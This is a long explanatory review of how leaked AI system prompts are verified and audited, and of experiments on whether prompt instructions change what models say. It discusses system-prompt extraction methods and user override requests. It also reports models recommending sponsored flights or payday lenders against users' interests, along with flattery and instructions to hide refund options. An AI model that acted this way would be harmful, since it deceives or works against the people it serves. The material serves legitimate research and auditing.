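If a prompt is found in the company's own files, a model didn't invent it. Willison (2025), in *Leaked Windsurf prompt*, described a rumour that the prompt for Windsurf, a program for writing code, cast the model as a coder who "desperately needs money for your mother's cancer treatment". He installed the program and found the text in its files, so the people who posted it online hadn't made it up. But companies leave unused text in their software, so the file alone doesn't prove that Windsurf ever sent those words to a model. The same doubt applies to the Grok personas that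 may have been prototypes.

A match between a leaked prompt and an official one is stronger evidence that the leak is real if the leak came first. The user who captured Grok 3's prompt could not have copied the official file, because xAI had not yet released it. Zheng and colleagues later extracted text from Grok 4.1 Fast that scored 0.89 out of 1 for similarity to an official Grok prompt. That match is weaker evidence because xAI had already put the official text online, where the model could have learned it.

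### Why repeated extraction helps

Someone without access to the company's files can at least ask the chatbot again. Suppose a customer of Harrow Kitchen, the invented shop, gets its support bot to recite its prompt, and the text includes the line against mentioning refunds. She wants to know whether the real prompt contains that line. The numbers that follow are also invented.

Suppose a researcher starts with even odds that a line in a leaked prompt is real. Suppose also that the bot includes the line in 80% of extractions if it is in the prompt, and makes up the same line in 10% of them if it isn't. One extraction that contains the line is therefore eight times as likely if the line is real, which raises her estimate from 50% to 89%. If three separate sessions all produce the line, she can multiply the probabilities, which gives 0.512 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) if the line is real and 0.001 (0.1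 × 0.1 × 0.1) if it isn't. Her estimate rises to 99.8%.

She can multiply the probabilities only if the errors are independent, meaning that an invention in one session does not make the same invention more likely in the next. Suppose the shop may have deleted the line last year, after someone posted the old prompt online. If the line is gone, there is a one-in-five chance that the model learned the old leak in training and recites the line in 80% of sessions, as often as it would a real instruction. Otherwise it invents the line in 10% of sessions, as before. The probability of three matching extractions when the line is gone is then 0.2 × 0.8³ + 0.8 × 0.1³, or about 0.103, roughly a hundred times higher than before.

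| Sessions that all produce the line | Chance it is real, if errors are independent | Chance it is real, if the model may have learned an old leak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 77% |
| 2 | 98% | 82% |
| 3 | 99.8% | 83% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 83% |

After the third session, she learns almost nothing more by asking again. Getting the same text each time has ruled out improvisation, but it can't show whether the model is repeating a current instruction or a memorised one. For that she would need different evidence, such as a line in the same text about a product that the shop launched after the model's training ended.

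### When every session shares the same error

Claude Opus 4.5 gave Weiss a text that it presented as a section of its system message, headed "soul_overview". He regenerated the reply ten times, and the only difference was one dropped parenthetical remark. A model improvising thousands of words would be very unlikely to repeat itself so closely. But Anthropic had used the document in training, and it was not in the system prompt. The ten replies were good evidence that a fixed text existed, but misleading about where it was.

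Those replies also all continued the same conversation. Another user's version, obtained from a different starting point, gave Weiss a more independent check, and some sections matched his word for word. He still wrote that he could not rule out "consistent hallucination", though he thought it unlikely.

Extractions can also agree with one another because they all leave out the same text. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito's *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023) included a test from March 2024 on Claude 3 Sonnet, whose official prompt Askell had posted earlier that month. The extractions agreed with one another, but they all lacked three official sentences and contained an extra one about links and videos. The missing sentences covered stereotypes, controversial topics and widely held views that Claude might disagree with, the passages that someone looking for political steering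 would most want to read. The researchers thought that Anthropic might have changed the prompt in the meantime. That is plausible, especially given the extra sentence, but the model could also have skipped the same three sentences every time.

The problem extends beyond system prompts. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh and Shokri, 2026) found that techniques for detecting false output from language models detect consistency rather than correctness.

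Zheng and colleagues make the best case for relying on agreement. In controlled tests, where they knew the true prompt, agreement between extractions correlated closely with accuracy (0.94). They then counted extraction as successful for all 41 commercial models because the results for each agreed well enough. But they judged only about 2% of the results to be verbatim, and 68% contained little more than a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless. A model could make up generic guidelines consistently, so agreement is weaker evidence that they are real than it would be for a long and peculiar text like Weiss's.

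### The checks behind the 88-product audit

As one of two checks on the archived prompts in their audit, Lin and colleagues asked the archives' maintainers about their methods. The maintainers said they extracted each prompt several times in separate sessions, to make sure the model was not inventing it, and checked that the text was coherent and plausible for the product. These steps should catch most improvised text, but they would not catch a memorised prompt or a passage that the model always leaves out. This evidence also relies on the maintainers' own account of what they did.

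The researchers then looked for the same product in the other archives and measured how much the texts had in common. They used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient:

Overlap = 2 × matched characters ÷ (characters in text A + characters in text B)

The result is 100% for identical texts and 0% for texts with nothing in common. When several archives had a prompt for the same product, the researchers kept the highest score.

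| Result for the 88 prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| No match in another archive | 38 |
| A match with 70% overlap or less | 28 |
| A match with more than 70% overlap | 22 |
| Of those 22, more than 90% overlap | 12 |
| Of those 12, at least 99% overlap | 8 |

Only a quarter of the prompts had strong support from a second archive, while 43% had none and depend on the maintainers' checks. A genuine prompt can still score low. In a few cases, the nearest match was for a different generation of the product, as when the researchers compared Grok-1 with Grok-2. The formula also lowers the score when two prompts differ in length. Even if the 237,000-character Claude prompt contained all of the 102,000-character one, their overlap would be only 2 × 102,000 ÷ (102,000 + 237,000), or about 60%.

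Containment, which Patsakis and colleagues used for their matched Claude pairs, would be 100% for the same two texts. It is more useful here because it shows whether the longer text confirms the shorter one.

High overlap between archives is good evidence that a leaked prompt is real only if the archives' maintainers captured the text separately. Lin and colleagues treat high overlap between independently maintained archives as confirmation that nobody fabricated the prompts. But two volunteers can copy the same post from X, and their files will match perfectly even if the post was a forgery. Shared typing errors or identical odd line breaks would suggest that they copied the text from a common source.

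Small changes also barely lower an overlap score. If someone added one false sentence of 100 characters to a 102,000-character prompt, the altered copy would still score 99.95% against the original. The instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump was about the same length as that sentence. Comparing the two texts line by line is a better check for tampering than a percentage.

### Estimating whether an extraction is correct

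Zhang and colleagues were early to measure agreement between extractions. They gave prompts they already knew to 11 language models, including GPT-4, and collected many extractions of each prompt. They also trained a separate, smaller model on 16,000 extractions to estimate how much of the true prompt an extraction contained, based on how well it agreed with the others. The method requires only an ordinary user's ability to ask questions.

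The method worked well on the systems of the time. When the estimate was at least 90%, the extraction succeeded more than 90% of the time for most of the models shown, and more than 80% of the time for the weakest, Alpaca-7B. But an extraction counted as a success if it recovered at least 90% of the prompt's words in order, so it could still be missing a sentence. Added text did not count against an extraction either, so one that contained the whole prompt plus three invented rules would have been a success.

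The test prompts were also short. In one of the three sources, they came from conversations of at most 256 tokens, a fraction of the length of a current Claude prompt. The results do not show how well the method would work on 20,000 words of tool descriptions.

### Testing a prompt from the product's answers

A different approach ignores what the chatbot says about its instructions and looks at how it answers ordinary questions. Levin and colleagues introduced a test of this kind in 2025, called Prompt Detective, so that companies could find out whether someone else was using their prompts. Kröger and Barkett describe it in detail. Applied to a leak, it would work as follows:

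1. The tester puts the same questions to the product and to a copy of the same model running the leaked prompt, and collects several answers to each.
2. Software converts every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the lists for each system.
3. The tester calculates how similar the two averages are.
4. The tester shuffles the answers to each question between the two systems at random, recalculates the similarity, and repeats this many times.
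5. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a similarity as low as the real one, the tester concludes that the prompts differ.

Any other result means only that there isn't enough evidence of a difference. The test can therefore provide evidence against a leaked prompt but can never prove it genuine, and a tester who asks too few questions will fail to reject a fake.

Kröger and Barkett used the test to look for ideological steering. They wrote pairs of prompts, one neutral and one that gave the model a religious outlook or a belief in a conspiracy theory, and compared the answers to general questions. They told the model in the conspiracy prompts not to mention its belief. They also altered Grok 4's official prompt to favour a conservative Christian worldview. Across all their experiments, the test missed 10 of 454 altered prompts and raised a false alarm in 5 of 196 comparisons where nothing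 had changed. The error rates are low, but the alterations changed the model's whole outlook, and the Grok result came from 50 comparisons with a single altered prompt.

The test may be too sensitive for checking leaks. Levin and colleagues found that even typos in a system prompt could produce a detectable difference. A leaked prompt that was accurate except for a missing date or tool description might fail, and so might an exact copy if the product added search results to the conversation.

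Other differences between the two systems can also cause a failure. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) presents a related test of whether a service runs the model it claims to. The tester needs full access to a reference model, which rules out Claude and ChatGPT. A mismatch could come from added instructions, further training, a compressed version of the model or a different model. In *AgentProv*, adding a system message consisting of a single space changed the verdict of an existing identity test for three of five openly available models.

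*AgentProv* identifies a model by how it uses tools. A blank or very short system message never changed the result, but a customer-service prompt of about 50 tokens changed it for one model in five. A tester could use a method like this to confirm that the model is the same before checking the prompt.

*Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to Prompt Detective. It also compares the meaning of answers, but adds a third set, produced under an unrelated prompt for the same kind of work. The test is whether the product's answers are closer to the suspected prompt's answers than the unrelated prompt's answers are. This is less strict than testing whether two sets of answers differ at all, and the tester doesn't need to know which model the product uses.

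The researchers tested the method on four models and eight sets of questions, using 288,000 answers. They measured accuracy as the chance that a question answered under a reworded copy of the prompt scores higher than one answered under an unrelated prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The average was 0.876 when both systems ran the same model and 0.725 when they ran different ones. The method did no better than guessing in 11 of the 128 combinations of models and question sets, though the researchers blame five of these on a faulty dataset.

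| Method | What the tester needs | Errors in tests | Main weakness for checking a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | The product and a trained estimator | Under 10% of confident verdicts wrong for most models shown | Ignores invented additions |
| Prompt Detective, as Kröger and Barkett used it | The product and the same model running the leaked prompt | 2% of changes missed, 3% false alarms | Rejects a prompt over trivial differences |
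| Chen and colleagues | The product, a model running the leaked prompt, and an unrelated prompt | Accuracy of 0.876 on the same model, 0.725 across models | Accepts a paraphrase |

Chen and colleagues also propose a simple vote. The tester asks 25 questions and declares a match if the product is closer to the suspected prompt on more than half of them. They calculate that this would catch more than 99.9% of copies, assuming that the questions are independent, which they acknowledge is only approximately true. The figure applies only to real copies. For an unrelated prompt, the average difference in their model is about zero, so the product would be closer on roughly half the questions and the vote could go either way. A tester would need a stricter threshold before relying on the vote to authenticate a leak.

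Even a reliable match would confirm the gist of a leak more than its wording. The method still recognised prompts that another model had completely rewritten, with scores of at least 0.889. That helps catch someone who has stolen and disguised a prompt, but a journalist usually wants to know whether the company wrote a particular sentence. The method is also sensitive to small changes. Adding one sentence asking for a formal academic tone cut the score from 0.978 to 0.547 on a task with short answers, so a genuine leak that lacked a line about style could appear not to match the product.

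The choice of questions matters as much as the statistics. On a general-knowledge test, where most questions have one right answer, the choice of prompt explained less than 2% of the variation in answers, compared with 43% for mathematics problems that the model solved step by step. Chen and colleagues improved their results by choosing questions on which different prompts had already produced different answers. To check a leak like Grok's instruction about Musk and Trump, a tester would ask who spreads misinformation. If the questions were about cooking or tax, a copy of the prompt without that line would probably pass as easily as the real one.

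## An audit of 88 products from their leaked prompts

Researchers who accept most of an archive as genuine can compare how different companies' instructions treat users. The fullest attempt so far is *AISPA*, in which Lin and colleagues judged the prompts of 88 commercial products almost sentence by sentence. They asked whether each instruction works for or against the user, whereas Patsakis and colleagues sorted the passages in their prompts by what each one does.

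### How the auditors labelled a prompt

The auditors looked for eight kinds of instruction, which they call dimensions, and tied each to articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They tied privacy, for example, to Article 12, which protects private life and correspondence. Each dimension covers both good and bad instructions. The examples below paraphrase real prompts.

| Dimension | A protective instruction | A problematic instruction |
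|---|---|---|
| Identity transparency | Say that you are not a person | Never say that you are an AI |
| Truthfulness | Never lie or make things up | Ignore a command that makes no sense, and do not tell the user |
| Privacy | Warn users that others will see shared data | Use personal information in answers without saying so |
| Tool and action safety | Never suggest harmful commands | If a command's expected output is missing, assume that it worked |
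| User agency | Do only what the user asked | Steer the conversation somewhere the user did not ask to go |
| Unsafe requests | Put safety rules above user requests | Apply no limits to violent sexual fiction |
| Harm prevention | Address a person's distress before their request | Refuse all support on emotional topics |
| Fairness and neutrality | Stay polite and neutral | Be willing to say anything, however offensive |

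Auditors label spans, each usually a single sentence or several neighbouring sentences with the same purpose. For each relevant dimension, they give the span a label, called an "entry", of +1 if it is protective or −1 if it is problematic. They skip instructions that the product could not work without ("core logic"), such as an order to store user preferences with a particular tool. If the same sentence also forbids storing sensitive information, they label only that clause.

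A reader can mark the prompt of Harrow Kitchen, the invented shop, by hand. The lines about the bot's job and about looking up orders are core logic, and the eighty-word limit has no bearing on any dimension. "Never ask a customer for a password or a full card number" is protective under privacy. "Do not mention refunds unless the customer asks for one" is attached to a core instruction to offer repair or store credit. It is problematic under truthfulness because the customer gets an incomplete account of her options. An auditor could also mark it as problematic under user agency because it steers her away from the option that costs the shop most. The prompt would then have one protective label and two problematic ones, all from two sentences.

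The real audit had three rounds:

1. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 read each prompt once per dimension and proposed spans and labels, with instructions to include doubtful cases.
2. Six trained annotators accepted, rejected or changed the proposals, and could add spans that the model had missed.
3. Three experts reviewed what was left, and kept a problematic label only if all three agreed.

Lin and colleagues required unanimity because a false accusation could damage a product's reputation, while overlooking a protective line does less harm. Their count of problematic instructions is therefore cautious. But the experts met and settled the labels together, so their agreement is weaker evidence than three independent judgments would have been. The annotators agreed closely (0.933 out of 1), but only on a practice set of 20 spans, after which each worked alone on a share of the prompts.

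### What they found

Of the 88 products, 87 (98.9%) had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) had one in every dimension. Fourteen of those 21 were general-purpose chatbots. Protective instructions on truthfulness and user agency each appeared in more than 90% of products, while those on privacy and unsafe requests each appeared in about 60%.

The auditors found at least one problematic instruction in 34 products (38.6%). Problems with user agency were the most common, appearing in 18.2% of products, largely because companies had told coding assistants and autonomous agents to carry out plans without asking first. Many people who use a coding agent want it to do that, so some of the instructions counted as problematic are much less troubling than an order to deny being an AI.

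The abstract gives the size of the audit as 3,249 instructions, but the detailed results account for only 2,464 entries. Reviewers labeled 1,818 spans, 441 of which were relevant to two or more dimensions, producing 2,420 entries, with 2,346 protective and 74 problematic. The experts set aside another 44 entries as a grey area. The larger total may include proposals that the reviewers rejected, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The choice of total affects the share of problematic entries but not the percentages of products. For that share, 74 out of 2,420, or about 3%, is the better figure because both numbers come from the final labels.

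The share of products with a problematic instruction was 67% in the first quarter of 2025, 19% in the third and 29% in the fourth. The analysis excludes four products from 2026, which leaves 84 across five periods (2024 and the four quarters of 2025), an average of about 17 each. In a group of that size, the rise from 19% to 29% would be about two products. The periods also contain different products, so part of the fall after the first quarter may reflect which prompts volunteers happened to capture.

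The average number of protective and problematic entries per product varied widely by company. Anthropic averaged 62.3 protective entries and 0.1 problematic ones. The next-highest protective averages were 42.0 for Amazon and 39.5 for the coding assistant Cline. The chatbot service Venice AI was the only one that averaged more problematic entries (3.0) than protective ones (2.0). The researchers also compared six generations of the main chatbots from three companies.

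| Company | Protective entries, oldest prompt | Protective entries, newest prompt | Problematic entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 81 (Claude Opus 4.6) | One in the whole series |
| OpenAI | 25 (GPT-4o) | 83 (GPT-5.2 Thinking) | One in the whole series |
| xAI | 5 (Grok-1) | 21 (Grok 4.2) | 4 in Grok-1, 6 in Grok-2, none in Grok 4, 2 in Grok 4.2 |

Grok 4's clean score is surprising because in July 2025 its prompt included an instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. The experts may have found that line acceptable or put it in the grey area, or the archived copy may date from a time when the prompt didn't include it. An audit of one capture per product can easily miss a short-lived instruction, such as the one about Musk and Trump in Grok's prompt in February 2025.

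### The grey area

The experts judged 29 spans from 15 products to be risky but not clearly problematic. Some were instructions to pass as human, or to answer the question "what are you" with a poetic evasion. One prompt included the instruction to "GO WILD with mimicking a human being". Other spans encouraged emotional dependency by presenting the chatbot as a friend and forbidding it to suggest ending a conversation. Anthropic, by contrast, asks Claude in its published prompt to let people leave when they want to.

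Another group of prompts let users override the chatbot's default behaviour at any time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that this respects users' choices, but warn that it could let them switch off protections. The remaining spans concerned political or unrestricted content, such as instructions to avoid "woke" answers or to allow offensive material. One described a chatbot that could argue for or against any political position. Anthropic's published prompt has Claude do much the same, but end by presenting opposing views.

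The experts' boundary between grey and problematic instructions is unclear. They put "Never end or suggest ending the conversation" in the grey area, but the problematic examples include a prompt containing the line "I never close a conversation with my answer." They also labelled one permission for unrestricted sexual fiction problematic but a broader permission for sexual and offensive content grey. The surrounding text may justify the difference, or a single expert may have objected, which was enough to block a problematic label.

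If none of the 15 products with grey-area spans were among the 34 with problematic ones, a less cautious panel could have flagged 49 of the 88 products (56%) instead of 34 (39%).

### Why a higher count may not mean more protection

The number of protective entries depends heavily on a prompt's length. From 2024 to the end of 2025, the average number per product rose from 15.0 to 38.4, but the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000. Protective entries per 1,000 characters therefore fell from about 1.7 to less than 1.3. The Claude Opus 4.6 prompt, with 81 entries in 102,000 characters, had 0.8 per 1,000.

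Density is also an unfair measure, because adding a long manual for a search tool lowers it without weakening a rule about suicide. But a higher raw count doesn't show that companies became more careful, since their prompts also got longer. The count also depends on how much of a prompt a volunteer captured. Another archive's copy of the Opus 4.6 prompt was more than twice as long as the audited one and might have scored higher. When Patsakis and colleagues adjusted for length, Anthropic's prompts mentioned harmful subjects about as often as xAI's, although the newest Claude prompt in the audit has nearly four times as many protective entries as the newest Grok prompt.

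Some of the counting rules favour certain kinds of text. A sentence about refusing dangerous requests can score under both unsafe requests and harm prevention, which occurred together 109 times. Even "I am Claude, an AI assistant made by Anthropic" earns a point for transparency. The researchers tie truthfulness partly to Article 27 of the Declaration, which protects authors' interests. If they counted copyright rules as protective for that reason, Anthropic probably gained the most, because Patsakis and colleagues found 4,569 terms related to legal risk in its prompts and 681 in OpenAI's, and copyright was the most common subject across all companies. A ban on reproducing song lyrics protects musicians and Anthropic more than it protects the user.

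Short prompts have the opposite problem. The audit includes a score for each product's balance:

Balance = (protective − problematic) ÷ (protective + problematic) × 100%

Most products scored close to 100%. The lowest score was −20%, which is also the balance that Venice AI's averages would give. All the lowest-scoring products had prompts under four kilobytes, with so few protective entries that one or two bad lines could lower the score sharply. Harrow Kitchen would get −33%, although the password rule may matter more to its customers than dozens of extra lines.

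A missing instruction may also be unnecessary. Many prompts have no rules on unsafe requests, which Lin and colleagues call a genuine design gap. But the developer may already have trained the model to refuse such requests, or the operator may screen them with a separate filter. A company that builds a coding tool on a well-trained model has little reason to repeat the developer's rules.

A protective line can be a response to a model's bad behavior. In April 2025 OpenAI told ChatGPT to avoid flattery because the model had started flattering people, and xAI told Grok not to rely on Musk's stated beliefs because Grok had been looking them up. Both lines would probably count as protective, so a company that uses its prompt to correct a badly behaved model could score higher than one whose model never needed correcting.

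### Claude's part in the audit

Anthropic ranked first in the audit, but its own model, Claude, proposed the first labels. The researchers gave Claude the company and product name for each prompt, and Claude Opus 4.6's own prompt was among the 88. Claude might have been more likely to detect protective wording in Anthropic's prompts, or to miss problems there. Human reviewers could correct both errors, but a missing label is harder to catch than a wrong one in a 102,000-character prompt.

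The results give some reason to doubt that Claude strongly favoured its maker. OpenAI's newest prompt scored 83, two more than Anthropic's, and both companies' main chatbots had almost no problematic entries. OpenAI's average over all its products was lower, but that may have more to do with which products the archives contained than with favouritism. A better check, which the paper doesn't describe, would be to remove the names and repeat the first round with models from several other companies to see whether the ranking changes.

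### Which products are missing

The 88 products have fewer than 50 distinct names because the researchers counted successive versions separately. The 37 general-purpose chatbots share 13 names, and 18 of them are versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, with six generations of each. Grok-1 and Grok-2 account for 10 of the audit's 74 problematic entries. Each counts as much in the percentages as a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use today.

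The archives contain mostly well-known and easily extracted products, and the list includes no support bot for a shop, bank or phone company. Support bots handle refunds, complaints and cancellations, where the company's interests are most likely to conflict with the customer's. WhatsApp's instruction not to recommend a regulator came from a support bot. The 38.6% figure therefore describes mostly prominent AI products and can't be applied to chatbots in general.

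### The ethics of using leaked text

Lin and colleagues took all their prompts from public collections on GitHub and say they did not extract, reverse-engineer or solicit any themselves. Patsakis and colleagues also did no new extraction. They reported totals for each company to avoid spreading individual instructions that might help someone extract a prompt or get round a rule. The AISPA paper quotes many lines from prompts, usually without naming the product, but it ranks companies by name.

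Both teams still relied on people who had extracted the prompts. The best defence of this is that the text was already public, so analysing it exposes little more, and that users have few other ways to learn how companies instruct these products. Those instructions can matter a great deal. In one case that Lin and colleagues cite, a Shanghai court imprisoned two developers who had written system prompts to get round the ethical limits of their AI companion app and produce prohibited content for profit.

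That defence doesn't cover the private keys or developers' personal details in some leaked prompts, which a researcher has no good reason to republish. Fairness to the companies is another concern. The AISPA researchers asked the archives' maintainers how they worked, but do not report asking the ranked companies whether the texts were accurate or current. Asking might have caught some errors, though a company could also have used the chance to delay or object.

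### The law on extraction and reuse

A system prompt can be a trade secret in the US if it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot easily find it out, and if the company takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The law forbids obtaining a secret by "improper means", such as misrepresentation, but allows reverse engineering, or working out how a product was made by examining it. Bush and Gray write in *Prompt Injection Hacking*, a law firm's alert for business clients, that no court has definitively decided whether extracting a system prompt counts as improper means or reverse engineering.

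The closest test of whether a system prompt can be a trade secret involved OpenEvidence, which makes an AI assistant for doctors. In 2025 it sued three competitors, accusing two of them, Pathway Medical and Doximity, of trying to extract its system prompt, which it called one of its "crown jewels". It later folded its case against Pathway into the one against Doximity, which had bought Pathway. Doximity argued that the prompt could not be secret if anyone could get it by asking. OpenEvidence then dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims, but its breach-of-contract claim survived a motion to dismiss, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. OpenEvidence settled with the third competitor, Veracity Health, in late 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025) and with Doximity in October 2026 (Hughes, *OpenEvidence, Doximity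 settle thorny AI legal battle*, 2026), leaving the trade-secret question unanswered.

Bush and Gray think that existing cases favour treating extraction as improper. They cite a 1970 ruling that photographing an unfinished chemical plant from the air was improper, although nobody had trespassed. The comparison suits a competitor who gets in under false pretences. Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025) reported that OpenEvidence had accused Pathway of using stolen medical credentials. The comparison fits less well when a volunteer questions a public chatbot from his own account. According to Chambers' legal guide *Trade Secrets 2026*, courts may instead treat extraction as closer to reverse engineering.

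Researchers who only reuse leaked text can still be liable under US law, which also covers people who use a trade secret when they know, or have reason to know, that someone acquired it improperly (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2025). Lin and colleagues' statement that they extracted nothing therefore doesn't settle the legal question. A stronger argument would be that text available to anyone on GitHub is no longer secret. *Common Questions on AI and Trade Secrecy* (2025), a post on the law blog Written Description, adds that a company has arguably not taken reasonable precautions if simple prompting reveals the text. But the post also notes that courts give considerable weight to terms of use that restrict what customers may do.

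Those terms create a clearer risk for the volunteers than for the academics, since reading a prompt on GitHub doesn't involve agreeing to a contract with the chatbot's operator. But academics can lose that advantage if they verify the text by questioning the live product. Doing so usually means accepting the product's terms, some of which forbid reverse engineering.

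## Whether the instructions change what models say

Lin and colleagues' audit shows what companies asked their chatbots to do. A model may ignore an instruction, follow it only sometimes or respond in a way nobody intended, and only an experiment can show which.

### Testing a single line

The basic experiment is to ask the same model the same questions with and without the instruction. If nothing else changes, a consistent difference between the two sets of answers must come from the instruction. The tester has to repeat each question many times because chatbots generate text partly at random, so their answers can vary.

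Suppose a tester asks Harrow Kitchen's bot about a faulty kettle five times with the line against mentioning refunds, and five times without it. The bot mentions a refund in two of the first five answers and four of the second five. This sample is too small to show that the line made the difference. If the tester shuffled the ten answers and dealt them into two piles of five, the second pile would contain at least four of the six refund answers 26% of the time.

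She then runs 100 conversations of each kind. The bot mentions a refund in 22 with the line and 84 without it, a difference of 62 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.22 × 0.78 ÷ 100 + 0.84 × 0.16 ÷ 100) ≈ 0.11

The line therefore probably reduces mentions of refunds by between 51 and 73 points. If the bot had mentioned refunds in 78 conversations with the line, the difference would be only six points, which could be luck because the margin would still be 11 points. She would need more than 300 conversations of each kind to bring the margin below six points.

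Besides repeating the test, she should vary the question, since the line might work for kettles but not toasters. She should also try replacing the line with a harmless one of the same length, in case any extra text changes the answers. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), a study of eight models that anyone can download, found that one run through a political questionnaire gave an unreliable picture of a model's views. Wording, language and answer format could all shift the result. Turning off random word choice does not fix this, since it can make a model more sensitive to the prompt's wording.

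### Sponsored flights

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested a commercial instruction on 23 models. The system prompt made the model a booking assistant and encouraged, but did not order, it to favour certain sponsoring airlines. The user then asked for help choosing between a sponsored flight and another that cost little more than half as much. Eighteen of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it 83% of the time, GPT-5.1 50% and Claude Opus 4.5 28%. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

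In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on ten openly available models and two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials for each. They also tested whether users could defeat the steering by adding a request of at most thirty tokens to their message.

| What the user added, paraphrased | Sponsored picks, ten open models | Sponsored picks, two OpenAI models |
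|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

The most successful request combined the table with an instruction to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, though the paper's title credits the table. The instruction alone worked almost as well on the open models. The table may have helped with GPT-4o, which still chose the sponsored flight in 13 of 100 trials when given only the instruction.

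Maier and colleagues did not run the assistant without the sponsorship instruction, so the 46.9% does not measure the instruction's effect. Some models might occasionally recommend the more expensive flight anyway. The request to disregard sponsorship gives a rough idea of how often, because it does not tell the model to choose on price. With that request, sponsored picks fell to 3.7%, which suggests that the sponsorship instruction caused most of the original ones. But the request also warns the model that someone may be trying to influence it, so it is an imperfect substitute for deleting the instruction.

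Operators had less success than users when they tried to correct the bias. A system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced its sponsored picks from 45% to 26%. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the same kind of instruction backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, which often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. Claude Opus 4.5, with its extended reasoning switched off, recommended far fewer sponsored flights even when the prompt told it to serve only the company. Someone who read these prompts without testing them would have misjudged whether the assistant favored the customer or the company.

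The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to customers who seemed well off (64% on average) than to those who seemed poor (49%). When Maier and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo exact figures, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored picks by about 80 percentage points, while raising the website's commission from 1% to 20% barely changed them. The difference in treatment may be harmless, since a rich customer can better afford the more expensive flight. But someone reading the prompt would have had little reason to expect that an instruction about airlines would lead the models to treat customers unequally.

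The worst results came from an assistant told to promote payday lenders to a user in financial distress. Both OpenAI models did so in all 100 trials, and the open models did so in 95.8%. But the researchers counted keywords, so a reply that warned against payday loans would have counted as promotion. They checked 30 random replies and estimated that this inflated the count by less than 2%. Thirty replies are too few to establish that, because even if none was wrong, the true error rate could be as high as about 10%.

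The measured rate of flight recommendations also depended on the judge. The researchers used other language models to decide which flight each reply recommended, and the rate for the open models was 47%, 65% or 71% depending on which model judged the same replies. In an early version of the experiment, the rate appeared to be 4.7% because a limit on output length cut the judge off before it gave a verdict. The effect of the users' requests depended much less on the judge, with average rates under each request differing by less than five points between judges.

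### Political personas

System prompts can greatly change a model's political answers. In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) tested seven leading models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model rated 70 political statements on a five-point scale from "Strongly Disagree" to "Strongly Agree", under an ordinary system prompt and under 12 others that assigned it an ideological persona in 70 to 250 words. The personas leaned economically left or right, or socially libertarian or authoritarian, at three strengths. The researchers ran each combination of model, prompt and statement ten times, producing 63,700 answers.

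The personas moved the models' answers by an average of 24 to 33 points on scales from 0 to 100. Under the hardline authoritarian persona, the average score for favouring liberty over authority fell from about 56 to 6. The researchers gave one model, DeepSeek V3.1, a neutral persona as long as the extreme ones. The neutral persona moved its answers by 4 points, compared with an average of 38 for the extreme personas, so the content mattered far more than the length.

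The headline finding is that the choice of prompt explained about 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% in social scores, while the choice of model explained less than 3% of either. Variance measures how widely scores spread around their average, so these shares depend on how extreme the personas are. In this invented example, model B always scores four points higher than model A:

| Personas | Model A, left and right | Model B, left and right | Share explained by prompt | Share explained by model |
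|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | 80 and 20 | 84 and 24 | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| Mild | 55 and 45 | 59 and 49 | 86% | 14% |

With the extreme personas, the prompt moves the scores 30 points either side of the average, and the choice of model moves them 2 points. Squaring these distances gives 900 and 4, so the prompt accounts for 900 ÷ 904 of the variance, or about 99.6%. With the mild personas, the prompt moves the scores 5 points and the choice of model still moves them 2, so the prompt's share is 25 ÷ 29, or about 86%.

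Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt's high share of the variance results partly from their study's design. They cite an audit of 26 models in which the persona stayed fixed, the questionnaire's wording varied, and the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance. They argue that the models' small share in their study is still informative, because a model that did not respond to steering would have increased it. That is fair, but the example shows that extreme personas also shrink the models' share.

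The answer format probably exaggerated the effect too, because the models had to pick a label and could not explain both sides. They chose the neutral label 38% of the time with the ordinary prompt and 2% of the time with the most extreme left-wing persona. A chatbot writing a full answer might adopt a persona less completely.

Most companies' instructions are also much less direct than a persona that begins "You believe". In February 2025, xAI told Grok in its prompt to ignore certain sources but did not assign it an ideology. The 88% and 93% figures show that leading models will usually play a political role when told to, but do not measure how far an ordinary commercial prompt shifts their answers. Models can be steadier under weaker pressure. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) tested nine models on 24 issues, varying the questions in ways such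 as adding arguments or translating them. The models kept the same position in 118 of the 216 model-issue pairs.

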